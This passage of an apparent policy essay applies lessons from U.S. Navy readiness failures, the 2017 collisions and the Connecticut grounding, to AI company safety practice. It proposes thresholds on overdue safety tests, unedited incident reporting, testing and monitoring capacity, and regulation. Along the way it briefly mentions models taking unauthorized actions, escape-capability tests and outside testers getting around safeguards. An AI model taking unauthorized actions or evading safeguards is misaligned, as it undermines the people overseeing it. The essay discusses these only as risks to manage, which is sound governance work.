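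A limit this close to the normal level would also set off false alarms. If each of the 110 certifications had a 7 percent chance of being lapsed at any time, independently of the others, a count would find 12 or more lapsed about 8 percent of the time. False alarms would be more common in practice because lapses come in clusters, as when a ship spends months in the yard and misses several exercises. The Navy could have left ships under repair out of the count, or required two bad months in a row before raising an alarm.

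The harder problem is that the rule would have had to bind every command that needed the ships. If the Seventh Fleet's commander could have suspended it, it would only have added paperwork, and the Pacific Fleet above him needed the same ships. A complete halt would also have left some of Pacific Command's missile defense patrols without a ship until another arrived from the United States. The rule would therefore have had to bind Pacific Command too, so the Secretary of Defense would have had to issue it and accept the consequences.

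A graded rule would have been easier to obey. At 10 percent, it could have required commanders to cancel port visits and some of the region's yearly exercises, at least ten of which needed many ships. At 20 percent, it could have required the Secretary's signature for each mission that went ahead. The patrols against North Korean missiles would have continued, but a senior official would have known what the fleet was giving up to continue them.

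Nobody can say whether this rule would have prevented the collisions. It would have given crews time to train, but they might have spent that time on air defense. Even the navigation certification did not test the skills that three of the four crews lacked. The rule would also have given everyone a reason to pass weak crews, because each failure would have pushed the fleet closer to a halt. Whoever counts lapses and whoever grades crews should therefore both be outside the fleet.

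An AI company could apply the same idea to its safety tests. It might start no new training runs while more than a tenth of the required tests on existing models were overdue. It would need to weight the tests, because one missing test of whether a model can escape its environment could matter more than 20 missing tests of minor risks. The Navy's count was flawed because it gave a lapse in undersea warfare the same weight as one in navigation.

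### Warnings that reach the top

Before the collisions, many signs of trouble in the fleet never reached the people who could act on them. The U.S. Navy's reviewers reported in October 2017 that the surface force had recently begun to require reports of close calls and had promised not to punish people for making them. The reviewers wanted the reports to focus on what came before an incident rather than on its details.

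An AI company could measure some of the same things.

| In the fleet | In an AI company |
| --- | --- |
| Certifications out of date, and for how long | Required tests that are overdue, or that staff ran only on an older model |
| Training events cancelled for missions | Days of testing cut to meet a launch date |
| Faults that crews had recorded before inspectors arrived | Problems that staff had recorded before outside testers found them |
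| Close calls with other ships | Unauthorized actions by a model that staff caught before any harm |
| Sleep and hours on watch | Night alerts and working hours of the people who respond to them |

The third row is especially useful because it measures how well an organization knows its own weaknesses. The Navy's surface ships averaged only 18 percent on this measure for equipment faults. If outside testers find ten ways around a model's safeguards and the company had already listed eight, its staff understand the model fairly well, but if it had listed only two, its other safety claims deserve less trust.

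The closest equivalent to this at AI companies in 2026 was a mix of incident reports and Anthropic's regular risk reports. Companies wrote most of the incident reports after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI's leaders had not understood the early warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Senior managers could read some reports unedited, so that no one in between can soften the wording. If one report in ten contains a serious warning, a manager who reads ten at random each month has about a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). With 20 reports the chance is about 88 percent. The reading takes an hour or two. Outside evaluators could pick the sample so that managers' staff don't choose the reassuring reports.

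The case of the submarine Connecticut shows that this safeguard is not enough alone, because the warnings reached the people in charge. Cavanaugh recorded that the squadron wrote to the submarine's captain in July 2020 about "inadequate supervisory oversight" and "superficial self-assessment," and again in February 2021 about the crew's lack of improvement and his reluctance to accept criticism. That April, the submarine hit a pier in San Diego. The crew then stopped for a day, or at least a session, of safety training before leaving port.

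The investigation found that the USS Connecticut's officers had "missed a significant opportunity for self-reflection and improvement" after the submarine hit a pier, according to Breaking Defense (2022). Their superiors had two letters and the accident as warnings, but they sent the submarine on deployment anyway. Cavanaugh judged that they had followed the certification rules, so evidently no number of warnings was a reason under those rules to hold it back. An AI company should decide in advance what a bad indicator triggers, such as a pause, a second review or more staff, because once the indicator appears there will always be a launch to consider.

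Counts of close calls can also be misleading. A team that looks harder for close calls will report more of them, so a rising count in the first year may be a good sign. A manager who rewards low counts will get them, even if close calls are just as common.

### Promising only what is ready

The other safeguards take effect after someone has promised more than the organization can safely do. The U.S. Navy's reviewers wrote that the Navy could supply only a limited number of forces, and they wanted commanders to rank their missions against the ships available. The Seventh Fleet had instead been starting from the requests and cutting training time to meet them.

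Navy planners assigned 67 percent of each Japan-based ship's time to deployment, so they promised the equivalent of about 7.4 deployed ships at any time from the 11 cruisers and destroyers there. If they had set aside 26 percent for training, as they did for US-based ships, they could have promised about 4.5. Supplying 7.4 ships with trained crews would have required basing 18 in Japan. This probably overstates the difference, since part of the training period for US-based ships prepares crews to join a carrier group, but even half as much training would have reduced the promise to about 5.9 ships.

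An AI company can do a similar calculation before it announces a date. Suppose a full set of safety tests takes a team eight weeks and the company has two teams. They can test 13 models or major updates in a year. If the company plans 20, it has in effect decided to release seven with less testing, though its managers may not have noticed. The honest choices are to hire more teams, release fewer models or say openly that some will get a shorter test.

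Computing power is also limited. OpenAI estimated that monitoring needs 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. At that rate, a company with 100 units of computing power can run about 83 units of fully monitored work and needs the other 17 for monitoring. If research managers plan for 100 units of work, some of it will go unmonitored, or somebody will have to cancel experiments.

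Anthropic came closest to this kind of capacity limit in November 2026, when it delayed its next training run so that security work could catch up. But it was correcting an existing backlog, which a capacity limit is meant to prevent. The limit's weakness is that the company measures its own capacity, so a manager under pressure can declare, sometimes correctly, that automation has cut an eight-week test to one week. An outside evaluator could check by running the long and short versions on the same model and comparing the findings.

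### What if a rival does not stop?

All of these safeguards can delay work, which raises the hardest objection to borrowing them from the Navy. If the Seventh Fleet and the surface force disagreed about a destroyer, a common superior could decide, and a ship kept in port still belonged to the Navy. But if Anthropic stops a training run, OpenAI gains time. A careful company might lose its customers and researchers to a careless one, and people who took fewer precautions would then build the same dangerous models.

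The objection rests on too favorable a view of the Navy. Its commands always had common superiors, but in Japan those superiors did not decide which requests took priority. A common superior helps only if he knows about the conflict and is willing to disappoint someone. Naval Reactors works better because it can refuse before a dispute reaches the top.

The objection is also weaker for some safeguards than for others. Reading unedited reports takes a few hours. Giving a waiver an end date imposes no burden until the date arrives. A limit that takes effect early may delay work by a week, as the certification example shows. Companies can adopt all three safeguards regardless of what their rivals do.

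Precautions can save time. OpenAI lost two weeks on some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. An extra check that delays a project by two days saves time on average if it reduces the chance of a 14-day stoppage by more than about 14 percentage points. That is a large reduction, so saving time justifies quick precautions but few slow ones. This calculation also leaves out harm to others. Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in that it did nothing to cause, and a company that considers only its own losses will do too little to prevent such harm.

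Whether companies would agree to an expensive precaution, such as a pause of several months, depends largely on what each would do if its rivals stopped. Some may want to pause but fear doing so alone. For them, proof that the others had stopped could be enough, and embedded evaluators could provide it. But a company may prefer to keep going when its rivals stop, because that is when it gains most. An agreement that included such a company would need penalties as well as proof.

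The public evidence on whether rival companies would slow down is mixed. Altman agreed in September 2026 that companies needed to pace their work, and matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Days later, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. A chief executive can easily support a slowdown in public, so the company's behavior during a rival's pause would be better evidence. An agreement among competitors to delay their products could break competition law unless governments allowed it.

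Regulation answers the objection more directly because it gives the companies something like a common superior. If a law requires every developer to have an accepted safety case before a large training run, careful companies are no longer the only ones to bear that burden. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, and Amodei has proposed a legal limit on the pace of development. Large companies may like rules that smaller rivals find hard to afford, so their support doesn't prove that a rule is good. But a company that asks for a limit on itself has less excuse for not accepting one.

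A national law does not bind developers in other countries, so it only partly answers the objection while the United States and China are rivals. An American regulator could have to choose, as Pacific Command did, between accepting a system that isn't ready and leaving a demand it considers urgent unmet. The two governments could agree on limits, but each would need a way to check the other's large training runs, and neither would easily let foreign inspectors into its best laboratories.

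A regulator can also come under the pressure it is supposed to resist. Officials who are told to help the industry win a race will find it hard to reject a safety case from the leading company. The 1982 order gave the head of Naval Reactors a long term in office, technical staff and direct access to the Secretary because somebody would eventually want to use a ship before its reactor crew was ready. An AI regulator would need similar protection, and its oversight would have to cover all the dangerous work, including tests the public never sees.
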